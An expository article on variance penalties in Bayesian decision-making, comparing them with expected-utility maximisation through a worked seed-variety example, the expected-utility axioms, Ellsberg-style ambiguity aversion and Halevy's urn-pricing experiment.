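# Variance penalties in Bayesian decisions and when they beat expected-value maximisation

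## Predictive uncertainty and the rules that penalise it

A variance penalty is a deduction that a decision-maker takes from an option's expected payoff because the predictions for that option are widely spread. Investors use such penalties when they choose portfolios, engineers when they choose designs, and computer scientists when they train software to act on limited data. The setting here is Bayesian. The decision-maker describes unknown quantities with a probability distribution, revises that distribution as data arrive, and then ranks the options. The simplest ranking goes by average payoff alone. A penalised ranking scores each option as

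score = mean − (λ/2) × variance

where λ, the penalty coefficient, is zero or more and sets how heavily spread counts.

Opinions differ on whether the deduction improves decisions. Some consider it redundant because anyone who dislikes risk can express that in how they value payoffs. Its defenders argue that it reflects a reasonable dislike of unknown probabilities, protects against a wrong model, and corrects for the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking of several noisy estimates to be too high. Comparing these positions requires first specifying which variance the decision-maker deducts and what would count as doing better.

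### From prior to prediction

Suppose a grower is choosing between two seed varieties, A and B, and cares about the profit from the next plot, in hundreds of pounds. The unknown parameter for each variety is its true average profit per plot. Before any trials, the grower's prior for each true average is a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 36. Profits from single plots also vary around the true average because of weather and soil. The grower knows this variance, which is 64 for A and 144 for B.

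The grower has tried B on 32 plots, with an average profit of 7.75, and has never planted A. Bayes' rule combines the prior with these data to give the posterior, the distribution over the parameter after the data. When the distributions are normal and the noise variance is known, the precisions (one divided by the variance) of the prior and the data add up to the posterior precision. For B, the prior contributes 1/36 and the trials contribute 32/144, which together make 1/4, so the posterior variance is 4. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the trial average, weighted by precision, so one ninth of 10 plus eight ninths of 7.75 gives 8. The prior has pulled the estimate slightly above the trial average, an effect called shrinkage. A's posterior is the same as its prior because there are no data for A.

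The grower's profit will come from an actual plot, though, not from a true average. It follows the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of a future outcome averaged over the posterior distribution of the parameter. The predictive distribution is normal for both options, with mean 10 and variance 100 for A and mean 8 and variance 148 for B.

### Splitting the variance

Those variances of 148 and 100 each have two parts, and a standard identity, the law of total variance, separates them. Write Y for the future payoff and θ for the unknown parameters. Then

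Var(Y | data) = E[Var(Y | θ) | data] + Var(E[Y | θ] | data)

The first term on the right is outcome noise, the spread that would remain if the decision-maker knew θ. The second is parameter variance, the spread that comes from not knowing θ. Machine-learning researchers usually call the two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For the normal case with noise variance σ², prior variance τ² and n observations, the statisticians Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, write the sum as

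σ² + σ²τ² / (σ² + nτ²)

The predictive variance is 144 + 4 for variety B and, with n = 0, 64 + 36 for variety A. More trials reduce the parameter variance towards zero but do not change the noise.

Noise increases both parts of the predictive variance, since noisier data also leave more uncertainty about the parameter, so the split is less clean than the formula suggests. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) makes this point when it warns that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate completely. If B's plots had A's noise variance of 64, the same 32 trials would have reduced B's parameter variance to 1.9 instead of 4.

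How the predictive variance is divided also depends on what the analyst counts as a parameter. Chaudhuri and colleagues work through a case that fits an animal survey in which the number of animals present each day varies at random around an unknown rate, and the surveyor spots each animal with a known probability. If that probability is one half, and the rate has a posterior mean of 20 and a posterior variance of 2, the variance of tomorrow's count is 10.5. Of this, 5 comes from missed sightings, 5 from daily variation in the number of animals present, and 0.5 from uncertainty about the rate. A surveyor who treats tomorrow's number of animals as a parameter would report a parameter variance of 5.5, but no amount of past data would remove the 5 that comes from daily variation. When there are several unknowns, the share attributed to each can also depend on the order in which the analyst conditions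 on them, although the term left after conditioning on all of them stays the same.

The noise term can also measure model error rather than randomness. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) applies the split to statistical stand-ins for engineering simulations. The simulations are deterministic, so the same input and solver settings always give the same output. The fitted "noise" is the error of a stand-in that cannot reproduce every feature of the simulation, so the paper relabels it as model discrepancy.

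The total variance of a single yes-or-no outcome gives no information about how it splits into noise and parameter variance. If a coin that pays 1 for heads is certainly fair, the variance of one toss is 1/4, all of it noise. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the noise averages 1/6 and the parameter variance is 1/12, which again add up to 1/4. A decision-maker who penalises total variance will treat the two coins alike, whatever λ is.

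### The rules

The crudest approach is the plug-in rule, under which the decision-maker treats point estimates of the parameters as if they were the truth. A grower who plugs in trial averages has 7.75 for B and no number for A. Plugging in posterior means works better here, and it gives the same ranking as the full posterior because profit rises linearly with the true average. That agreement fails when the payoff is nonlinear. If a payoff is the square of an unknown quantity with posterior mean 3 and variance 4, the plug-in value is 9, while the true posterior average is 9 + 4 = 13. A plug-in user who also penalises variance can penalise only the noise, because the rule leaves out parameter uncertainty. In the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) warns that this omission risks disappointing results on new data.

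Under the expected-value rule, the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest posterior mean payoff. The expected-utility rule replaces payoff with utility, a numerical measure of how much the decision-maker values each payoff, which may rise more slowly as payoffs grow. The University of Bath lecture notes *Decision theory* define utility so that the value of a gamble equals the average utility of its outcomes, which means the option with the highest average utility is the one the decision-maker prefers. When utility depends only on the outcome, this rule needs only the posterior predictive distribution, so the split between parameter variance and noise does not affect the choice.

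Variance penalties come in at least two versions: one deducts λ/2 times the total predictive variance of the future payoff, and the other deducts only for the part due to uncertainty about θ. Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, study the second version for costs. They minimise the posterior mean of the expected cost plus a weight w times its posterior variance. For payoffs, the penalty is subtracted instead of added, and w becomes λ/2. Because they average over the noise before taking the variance, an option with highly variable outcomes incurs almost no penalty if its average is well established. In large samples, their penalty is proportional to the squared half-width of a confidence interval for the option's true expected cost, and they interpret it as a sacrifice made for robustness in actual performance.

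The lower-confidence-bound rule, also called pessimism, deducts k standard deviations of the parameter uncertainty instead of a multiple of the variance. With a normal posterior, this ranks options by a low percentile of their true average, such as the fifth percentile when k = 1.645. Standard deviations are in the same units as the payoff, so k stays the same whether payoffs are in pounds or pence, whereas λ has to change with the units. The deduction also shrinks more slowly than a variance penalty once data dominate the prior, because quadrupling the number of observations cuts the parameter variance to a quarter but the standard deviation only to a half.

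The grower's choice shows how far these rules can diverge.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 | 8 | A |
| Penalty on total variance | 10 − 50λ | 8 − 74λ | A for every λ |
| Penalty on parameter variance | 10 − 18λ | 8 − 2λ | B once λ exceeds 0.125 |
| Penalty of k parameter standard deviations | 10 − 6k | 8 − 2k | B once k exceeds 0.5 |

A has the higher mean and the smaller total variance, so a heavier penalty on total variance only widens its lead. But B has far less parameter variance, so a grower who penalises that alone will switch to B at quite a low λ. If the grower penalises parameter variance and noise with separate coefficients, B wins only if the coefficient on parameter variance exceeds 0.125 plus 2.5 times the coefficient on noise, which is impossible when the two coefficients are equal.

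A penalty on parameter variance also shrinks as data accumulate, while a penalty on noise does not. At λ = 0.5, the untried variety A scores 1 and B scores 7. Four trial plots of A with an average profit of 10 would reduce its parameter variance from 36 to about 11 and raise its score to 7.2, enough to reverse the choice.

Researchers sometimes use much larger coefficients than the ones in this example. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) describes FlatOPO, a lower-confidence-bound algorithm that sets k to the square root of 5d log(1/δ), where d is the number of unknown parameters and δ is the tolerated chance of error. With two unknown averages and δ at 5%, k is about 5.5, eleven times the value at which the grower abandons A.

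Some methods let the user weight parameter uncertainty and noise separately. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) does this in general form, with one measure of risk for outcomes given the parameters and another applied over the posterior. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, tested the idea on two simulators. They trained neural-network models on records from a system already in operation, then used the models to find control policies, giving parameter uncertainty and noise separate weights in a standard-deviation penalty. They ran the policies on the simulators and recorded the average cost and the error in the model's predicted costs. On an industrial-control simulator, penalising parameter uncertainty alone gave the best trade-off between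 average cost and prediction error, and adding a noise penalty made things worse. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best trade-offs came from policies with a heavy noise penalty, which the researchers attributed to the strong effect of turbulence on cost in the noisy regions. Two simulators are too few to support a general recommendation, but the experiment confirms that the better target for a penalty depends on the problem.

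### What it means to do better

At least five measures are in use for comparing such rules. One is posterior expected utility, which is the average utility of a choice given the data, assuming the posterior is correct. With utility equal to profit, A scores 2 higher than B. No rule can beat the expected-utility rule on this measure, because that rule always picks the choice that maximises it.

Prior-average performance is a rule's expected performance before the data arrive. For example, it could be the rule's average result across many growers, each with their own trials and with varieties whose true averages are drawn from the prior. *Decision theory* shows that this average can be computed one dataset at a time, so a rule that makes the best choice given each dataset also does best overall, provided the problems come from the assumed prior. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large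 Action Spaces* (2026) reports a simulation of bandit problems drawn from the prior, in which the decision-maker chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. On average, choosing the action with the highest estimated reward did better than choosing the one with the highest lower bound.

Regret is the payoff of the truly best option minus the payoff of the option chosen. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, fix the true payoffs and average the regret over the datasets they might have produced. Petrik and colleagues instead fix the dataset and let the true payoffs vary over the posterior. If the grower treats the two varieties as independent, B has a 38% chance of being the better one. Planting A nevertheless has an expected regret of about 1.65, against 3.65 for B. The grower can also be 95% confident that the regret will be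 no more than 8.4 with A, against 12.4 with B. Yet any grower who deducts more than half a standard deviation from each variety's expected payoff will plant B. Petrik and colleagues criticise lower-confidence-bound rules in general on these grounds, because an uncertain option may have a large upside and avoiding it can increase regret.

Worst-case performance is the result on the least favourable problem in a stated class. Suppose the class contains every pair of true averages within two posterior standard deviations of the estimates, so that A's average can be anywhere from −2 to 22 and B's anywhere from 4 to 12. B is then better for a grower who compares the lowest possible average profits (4 against −2), but A is better if the grower compares the largest possible regrets (14 against 18). Sometimes the rules differ little in the worst case. For bandits with average rewards between 0 and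 1, Xiao and colleagues proved that subtracting a suitable confidence margin, ignoring it, or even adding it all give a worst-case regret within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable. The three rules performed very differently on individual problems, and none was best on all of them.

The remaining test is how much money the chosen variety or portfolio earns on new data. This test doesn't require trusting the prior, but it is slow. If the true averages were 10 and 8, the grower would need about 208 plots of each variety before the gap of 2 amounted to two standard errors. It is also easy to confuse with testing whether a choice delivers what the decision-maker predicted for it. Simeone calls a shortfall from that prediction out-of-sample disappointment. Deducting 5 from every option's forecast would make disappointment rarer without changing any choices.

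Whether a penalty beats the expected-value rule can therefore depend on the yardstick.

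## The case for maximising expected utility and nothing more

Orthodox Bayesians judge a choice by its posterior expected utility. They accept that spread matters, but hold that someone who has stated their utility and posterior honestly has already allowed for it, so a further penalty can only make their choices worse.

### What the axioms deliver

The usual argument for averaging utilities, rather than combining them in some other way, comes from representation theorems, which derive the averaging from rules for consistent preference. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved such a theorem for lotteries with known probabilities. It assumes that the decision-maker can rank any two lotteries and that the rankings never run in a circle. *Decision theory* illustrates the problem with circular rankings using someone who would pay to swap carrot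 cake for banana cake, banana for chocolate, and chocolate for carrot. After three payments, this person has the cake they started with.

The most contested rule is independence, which requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. These rules, together with a continuity condition, imply that the person ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function.

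The utility function is fixed apart from its zero and its unit, so the gaps between utilities carry information as well as their order, and those gaps express attitudes to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If the utilities are 10 for walking dry and unencumbered, 5 for carrying an umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. Utilities of 8, 4 and 2 keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

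The statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences instead of taking them as given. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces his theory to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and to earlier work by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defined a person's probabilities by the bets that person would accept. Savage's decision-maker ranks acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. If the preferences satisfy his axioms, they match a ranking by expected utility under a utility function and exactly one probability distribution.

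Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* explains it as a rule to ignore, when comparing two acts, any states in which both have the same result. A penalty on total variance can break this rule. Suppose λ = 0.1, so the deduction is 0.05 times the variance, and the grower can choose either a certain 10 or an even chance of 6 or 16. The gamble has mean 11 and variance 25, so it scores 9.75 and the grower takes the certain 10. Now suppose the grower must choose before a coin toss. Heads pays 30 whatever the choice, and tails pays out the chosen option. The plan with the certain 10 scores 15 and the plan with the gamble scores 15.36, so the grower now prefers the gamble, although the only change is a prize that both plans share.

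A trader could exploit this. The grower would pay 0.2 before the toss to move from the certain 10 to the gamble, and after tails would pay another 0.2 to move back. The example shows that someone using the penalty may make a plan and then want to abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. It does not prove that they must lose money, because a grower who foresees the second trade can refuse the first.

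Savage's theorem doesn't mention parameters or statistical models. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2012), in *Classical Subjective Expected Utility*, added them by supposing that the decision-maker knows a set of models that contains the true one. They also required that whenever every model in the set makes one event at least as likely as another, the decision-maker is at least as willing to bet on it. Preferences that meet this condition and Savage's axioms amount to a prior over the models, an expected utility within each model, and an average of those expected utilities across models. After data arrive, the posterior replaces the prior. In the notation used for the variance split,

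E[ E[u(Y) | θ] | data ] = E[u(Y) | data]

The right-hand side contains only the posterior predictive distribution.

### The best plan and the best choice coincide

The axioms concern one choice at a time. A short proof extends the case to prior-average performance. Let d(x) be the option that a decision-maker plans to choose after seeing dataset x, and let U(θ, d) be the average utility of option d when the parameters are θ. The prior-average utility of the whole plan is

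∫∫ U(θ, d(x)) p(θ, x) dθ dx = ∫ [ ∫ U(θ, d(x)) p(θ | x) dθ ] p(x) dx

The bracketed expression is the posterior expected utility of the choice made after x. The weight p(x) is never negative, and the choice after one dataset does not restrict the choice after another, so maximising the bracketed expression separately for every dataset maximises the total. A penalised rule either picks options that are just as good or has lower posterior expected utility on some datasets and higher on none. Gopalan (2015), in *Admissibility of a posterior predictive decision rule*, proves the equivalent result for predictions of future data, where the loss depends on the next observation and the parameters can be integrated out.

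The grower's varieties show how large the loss can be. Before the 32 trials of B, its future posterior mean has mean 10 and variance 32 (the prior variance of 36 less the 4 that will remain). A grower who then plants whichever variety has the higher posterior mean can expect a profit of 12.26. A grower who deducts for parameter variance at λ = 0.5 will plant B unless its posterior mean falls below 2, and can expect 10.83. Planting either variety without looking at the trials gives an expected profit of 10, so the penalty loses 63% of the expected gain from using the trials.

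This proof does not require gambles to be repeated, so it avoids the objections to an older defence of expected utility. That defence relies on the laws of large numbers, by which average utility over many independent, similar gambles almost certainly approaches its expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three objections: people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, outcomes in a series may depend on one another, and even a probability of 1 is not a guarantee.

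If a decision-maker replaces a single prior with a set of priors and judges options by the worst of them, the choice planned before seeing data may differ from the choice made afterwards. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, gives an example with a policy whose expected effect is zero under every prior in the set. Before any data, always approving the policy has a worst-case expected loss of zero, the same as always rejecting it. If the decision-maker instead finds the worst posterior for each possible result and averages those losses, always approving has a loss of 2p − 1, where p is the accuracy of the data. At 90% accuracy the loss is 0.8, so approval now looks worse than rejection, and the gap widens as the data become more accurate. Lim notes that standard Bayesian decision theory, with its single prior, doesn't have this inconsistency.

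The last formal result in the orthodox case is admissibility. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well for every parameter value and strictly better for at least one. Gopalan proves that Bayesian prediction rules are admissible when the prior is proper (it integrates to one) and gives positive density to every parameter value, and the average loss varies continuously with the parameters. If a rival rule did at least as well everywhere and better at one value, continuity would make it better throughout a small neighbourhood of that value. The prior gives that neighbourhood some weight, so the rival would have a lower loss averaged over the prior, which contradicts the first proof. The theorem doesn't cover improper priors, such as a flat prior over the whole number line.

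Admissibility is a weak argument against penalties, because a penalised rule can be admissible too. In the grower's model, the weight of the prior mean in each posterior mean equals the posterior variance divided by the prior variance. Lowering the prior mean by λ/2 times the prior variance therefore lowers each posterior mean by λ/2 times its posterior variance, which is the penalty. At λ = 0.5, the prior mean falls by 9. A grower who expected new varieties to average 1 instead of 10, and who used no penalty, would have posterior means of 1 for A and 7 for B, the same as the penalised scores. The penalised rule is thus the expected-value rule for a prior with a lower mean, so the proof of admissibility applies to it too.

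Given this equivalence, an orthodox Bayesian can object that someone who really expects new varieties to average 1 should write that into the prior, and that someone who expects 10 has no reason to act as if it were 1. But a grower's choices between varieties don't show which of the two descriptions is correct. Critics of representation theorems make the same point more generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, arguing that choices that fit expected utility also fit other combinations of beliefs and decision rule.

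### The deduction already inside expected utility

When utility is a straight line in payoff, only the mean counts. When it is concave, so that each extra pound adds less than the one before, expected utility includes a deduction for spread. Write m and V for the mean and variance of the posterior predictive distribution. For payoffs near m,

u(Y) ≈ u(m) + u′(m)(Y − m) + ½u″(m)(Y − m)²

The middle term averages to zero, which leaves E[u(Y)] ≈ u(m) + ½u″(m)V. The certainty equivalent is the sure payoff that the person values as highly as the gamble, and to the same accuracy it is

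certainty equivalent ≈ m − (r/2) × V, where r = −u″(m)/u′(m)

The number r is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. The textbook chapter *Risk Aversion* derives this formula and limits it to small variances. For example, suppose someone with £100,000 and logarithmic utility faces an even chance of gaining or losing £20,000. The exact certainty equivalent is £97,980, and the formula gives £98,000. If the possible gain or loss is £80,000, the exact figure is £60,000, but the formula gives £68,000.

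For one combination of utility and prediction, the formula is exact at any variance. Let utility be −exp(−λy) and let the predictive distribution be normal. The average of exp(−λY) is then exp(−λm + λ²V/2), so the certainty equivalent is

m − (λ/2) × V

This identity, which Grossmann (2022) discusses for pay schemes, gives the penalised score, with λ as the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. If someone has exponential utility and normal predictions, deducting λ/2 times the total variance is the same as maximising expected utility. The identity does not cover the coin toss with a prize of 30, because its payoffs are not normal, and the two rules give different answers there.

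Reading λ as risk aversion also lets us check whether its size is plausible. With profits measured in hundreds of pounds, a grower with exponential utility and λ = 0.5 would pay £861 to avoid a bet with an equal chance of winning or losing £1,000. Few people are that cautious. With λ = 0.03, the grower would pay £148.

Dispersion can affect a decision through the loss function as well as through curved utility, and in estimation problems it can raise the answer instead of lowering it. One exercise in *Decision theory* sets the loss from estimating a rate θ by d at θ(θ − d)², so that errors cost more when the true rate is high. The best estimate is the posterior average of θ² divided by the posterior average of θ, which equals the posterior mean plus the variance divided by the mean. A maintenance firm whose breakdown rate has posterior mean 4 and variance 4 should therefore report 5, whereas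 a routine deduction for uncertainty would give a figure below 4.

### Counting risk twice

Suppose the grower has exponential utility with a coefficient of 0.03, and a neighbour offers £800 to rent the plot. Variety A has a predictive mean of 10 and variance of 100, so its certainty equivalent is 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, and planting beats the rent of 8. If the grower's adviser subtracts another 1.5 for risk, the score drops to 7 and the grower rents out the plot. This decision is a mistake by the grower's own utility, because the adviser has treated the grower as someone with a coefficient of 0.06.

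A second penalty can also fall on parameter variance alone. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, gives an approximation for a decision-maker whose aversion to parameter uncertainty, s, may differ from the aversion to noise, r:

certainty equivalent ≈ m − (r/2) × total variance − ((s − r)/2) × parameter variance

Expected utility sets s equal to r, so the last term vanishes. Parameter variance still counts as part of the total variance, but it is penalised at the same rate as noise. With r at 0.03, the grower would switch from A to B only if s exceeded 0.2, nearly seven times the aversion to ordinary risk.

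In a bet on one toss, an expected-utility maximiser therefore values the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias equally, just as someone who penalises total variance does. Marinacci quotes the engineer Armen Der Kiureghian on a similar choice between two structural designs with the same cost and average probability of failure. Der Kiureghian grants that most people would prefer the design whose failure probability is better known, but concludes that "aversion to uncertainty in failure probability is not logical".

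The conclusion is less odd than it sounds for a single structure. If one design fails with probability 1% and the other with probability 0 or 2%, equally likely, the owner of one building faces a 1% chance of collapse either way. An owner of 100 buildings expects one collapse under either design, but the variance is 0.99 for the first and 1.98 for the second, because all the buildings share the second design's unknown failure probability. If each further collapse is worse than the last, the owner will prefer the first design. The curved utility produces this preference without a separate variance penalty. Parameter uncertainty matters here because it makes the outcomes correlated, and the predictive distribution of the total includes that correlation. Parameter uncertainty can also count in an option's favour when someone may gather data before committing, since there is more to learn.

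### What the argument assumes

The proof of prior-average optimality is mathematically beyond dispute, but its practical force depends on its assumptions, starting with a prior that the decision-maker accepts. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) stresses that an action is Bayes-optimal only relative to someone's beliefs, and that calling it optimal is no evidence that those beliefs match reality. If new varieties do average 1, the "gloomy" grower has the right prior and the grower who expected 10 will do worse. Data usually reduce such disagreements, but Lim points out that conclusions can remain highly sensitive to the prior when the data cannot settle some feature of a problem. People who judge rules by their worst case decline to base a decision on any one prior.

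The true distribution must also be among those the model allows. Marinacci assumes that it is and acknowledges that this sets misspecification aside. The assumption can easily fail. If the grower ran all 32 trials of B in one season, that year's weather affected every plot, and the true uncertainty about B's long-run average is larger than the posterior variance of 4. The expected-utility rule then maximises expected utility under the wrong distribution. People who defend a penalty as insurance against a wrong model reject the assumption, so the optimality proof does not refute them. An orthodox Bayesian would reply that the grower should instead add a term for the season to the model.

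The case also requires beliefs to be computed exactly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines a model's beliefs as whatever a learning method produces, because ideal updating is often impossible in practice. Many decision-makers never compute a posterior and rank options by raw estimates, which exposes them to the optimizer's curse. The argument that variance penalties correct over-optimistic selection is strongest for these decision-makers and much weaker for those who rank options by correct posterior means, which already include shrinkage.

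Utility also has to be measured correctly, and the same paper concedes that it can be hard to know what the loss function should be. If a grower would lose the farm after one bad harvest, using profit as utility leaves out most of the risk. A modest penalty on total variance may then improve the decision by substituting for the curvature missing from the utility function. An orthodox Bayesian can accept the penalty as a repair but would prefer to correct the utility function.

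Finally, the axioms must be requirements of rationality. Savage's theorem needs a very rich set of acts. For any outcome, the set must include an act that produces it in every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the objection that no act could bring total bliss for everyone in a state where a meteor has wiped out humanity. The axioms also require people to treat uncertainty about a probability exactly as they treat the toss of a fair coin, and this requirement matters more for variance penalties. Marinacci sees no reason to expect this of people in general. Defenders of ambiguity aversion can accept the grower's prior, model, arithmetic and utility and still reject the requirement. They point to the preference for known over unknown odds that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

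## The case for an extra aversion to unknown probabilities

The economist Ellsberg argued that many people refuse to treat a guessed probability of one half like one known from counting, and that some of them still refuse after careful thought. If they are right, a decision-maker has reason to penalise parameter variance in addition to applying ordinary risk aversion.

### Ellsberg's urns

Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown proportion. A bet pays £100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but with either colour they prefer the known urn.

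Let q be someone's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies that q is below one half. Preferring it for a bet on black implies that 1 − q is below one half, so q is above one half. No value of q fits both choices. A different utility function can't explain these choices, because every bet pays either £100 or nothing. A dislike of total variance can't explain them either, because if q is one half, the two urns give bets with the same total variance, just like the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias.

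Ellsberg's other example has a single urn with 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". The first preference implies that black is more probable than red, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow wins in both bets. Together they violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only by adding the same prize for yellow to each bet.

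People who choose this way are at least following a policy of taking the bet with known odds. Their defenders see it as a response to the quality of the evidence. Someone who has counted the balls and someone who knows nothing about the urn's contents may both put the chance of red at one half, but only the person who counted has a reason to prefer that number to 0.4. An orthodox Bayesian would reply that anyone who bets has to act on some number, and that how far new data would move that number already reflects how weak the evidence is.

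### Two ways to model the preference

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a model called maxmin expected utility. Instead of one probability distribution, the decision-maker has a set of them, and values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set:

value = min over π in C of E_π[u(Y)]

Here C is the set and π is one distribution in it. Suppose someone whose utility equals money thinks the unknown urn contains either 36 or 64 red balls. In the worst case, a bet on either colour from that urn is worth £36, while either bet on the known urn is worth £50. This reproduces Ellsberg's pattern, but the £36 value does not depend on how likely each composition is. The size of the set also doesn't distinguish poor information from caution, since either could make the set wide.

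Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two. Their decision-maker puts probabilities on the candidate distributions, works out the expected utility under each one, and then averages a transformation φ of those expected utilities. With a posterior over parameters θ, the formula is

value = E[ φ( E[u(Y) | θ] ) | data ]

The posterior describes the uncertainty about θ, and the curvature of φ describes how much the person dislikes that uncertainty. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to expected utility. If φ is concave, the person prefers options whose expected utility varies little with θ.

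Suppose φ is the square root and the two compositions of the unknown urn are equally likely. A bet on red has an expected payoff of £36 or £64, whose square roots are 6 and 8. Their average is 7, so a bet on red, or likewise on black, is worth as much as a sure £49. The known urn is worth £50 for either colour, so this person would pay up to £1 to bet on it instead. A more sharply curved φ would lower the value of the unknown urn towards the maxmin figure of £36.

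One difficulty is that people's choices don't directly reveal their probabilities over distributions. Denti and Pomatto's *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (2022) gives axioms for the smooth model for the case where the decision-maker believes that enough data would reveal the true distribution. The grower's problem fits this case, because enough trial plots would reveal each variety's true average.

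### A separate charge for parameter variance

The smooth model also leads to a penalty formula. In *Alpha as ambiguity*, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2013) derive the counterpart of the classic approximation for risk aversion, the three-term formula that Marinacci also uses. It follows from applying the classic approximation twice.

As before, r is the aversion to noise and s the aversion to parameter uncertainty. If θ were known, the person would value the option at the sure payoff

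c(θ) ≈ E[Y | θ] − (r/2) × Var(Y | θ)

Since θ is unknown, c(θ) is itself uncertain, and the person values this uncertain quantity using s:

value ≈ E[c(θ)] − (s/2) × Var(c(θ))

The average of c(θ) is the posterior mean payoff m less r/2 times the outcome noise. When the uncertainty is small, the variance of c(θ) is close to the parameter variance. Substituting these gives

value ≈ m − (r/2) × noise − (s/2) × parameter variance

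This is Marinacci's formula with total variance split into its two parts. The extra coefficient s − r in that formula equals u′(m) times −φ″/φ′, with φ's derivatives taken at u(m), so it is positive whenever φ is concave. In the urn example, r is 0 and s is 0.01 at a payoff of £50. The parameter variance is 14² = 196, so the formula gives a deduction of £0.98, compared with the exact figure of £1.

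For a person who is neutral towards ordinary risk, r is zero and the formula becomes the mean minus s/2 times the parameter variance. This is the penalty that Wu and colleagues study, with λ equal to s. It is exact when the posterior is normal and φ is exponential, so the grower's penalised scores of 10 − 18λ and 8 − 2λ can be read as the true values of the two varieties to someone with these preferences. The smooth model is therefore the clearest foundation for penalising parameter variance alone. It does not justify an extra penalty on noise, and the size of λ depends on the decision-maker's taste.

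The penalty can be mild in practice, as when an investor chooses between cash and a fund whose expected return is 4 percentage points higher. Suppose the noise in the fund's return has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the uncertainty about its expected return has a standard deviation of 2 points. With r and s both equal to 2, the investor should put 49.5% of their wealth in the fund under the formula. Raising s to 50 lowers this only to 40%, because the parameter variance is one hundredth of the noise variance.

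Maccheroni and colleagues also consider investors who can hold a risky asset with known odds alongside the ambiguous one. They find that these investors buy the ambiguous asset if its alpha is positive and bet against it if its alpha is negative, where alpha is the part of its expected return that its link with the risky asset does not explain. In both cases, greater ambiguity aversion shrinks the position.

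### How people price the urns

*Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) tested whether people who avoid unknown odds also mishandle known odds that come in two stages. At a Canadian university, 142 participants each bet on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four ten-ball urns. They chose their own colours, so they had no reason to fear that someone had stacked the urn with unknown odds against them. They then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer generated a random offer for each bet, and participants sold at that offer if it exceeded their price, which gave them a reason to be truthful. In the main round, 104 people could win $2 per urn, and in a repeat with stricter procedures, 38 people could win $20.

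| Urn | Red balls out of ten | Variance of the chance of winning | Mean price, $2 prize | Mean price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half | 5 | 0 | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown | undisclosed | depends on beliefs | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Ticket | 0 to 10, equally likely | 0.10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 or 10, equally likely | 0.25 | $0.95 | $7.74 |

The half-and-half, ticket and all-or-nothing urns all give a one-half chance of winning. Anyone who combines the probabilities correctly, which economists call reducing a compound lottery, and cares only about the overall chance should price them equally. Only 23 of the 142 participants did, and 22 of them also gave the unknown urn the same price as the half-and-half urn. Of the other 119, 113 priced the unknown urn differently from the half-and-half urn. Halevy concluded that any theory describing ambiguity aversion must also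 account for the failure to reduce compound lotteries.

A variance penalty fits the observed prices poorly. The all-or-nothing urn has two and a half times the parameter variance of the ticket urn, so under the penalty it should have the lowest price of the three urns with known odds. Its average price was instead slightly higher than the ticket urn's in both rounds. In the $20 round, the extra coefficient s − r implied by the discount is about 0.056 per dollar for the ticket urn and about 0.013 for the all-or-nothing urn.

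These averages combine different kinds of people. Halevy sorted participants by their prices for the three urns with known odds. He placed 47 unclear cases by how close their prices were for the half-and-half and all-or-nothing urns. He classified 58 people as consistently disliking or consistently liking spread in the urn's composition, a pattern that a parameter-variance penalty could describe. Another 58 gave similar prices to the half-and-half and all-or-nothing urns but a different price to the ticket urn, as if they disliked combining two stages of chance. Expected utility fitted 25 people, and only one fitted the version of maxmin in which people reduce compound lotteries and penalise only unknown odds.

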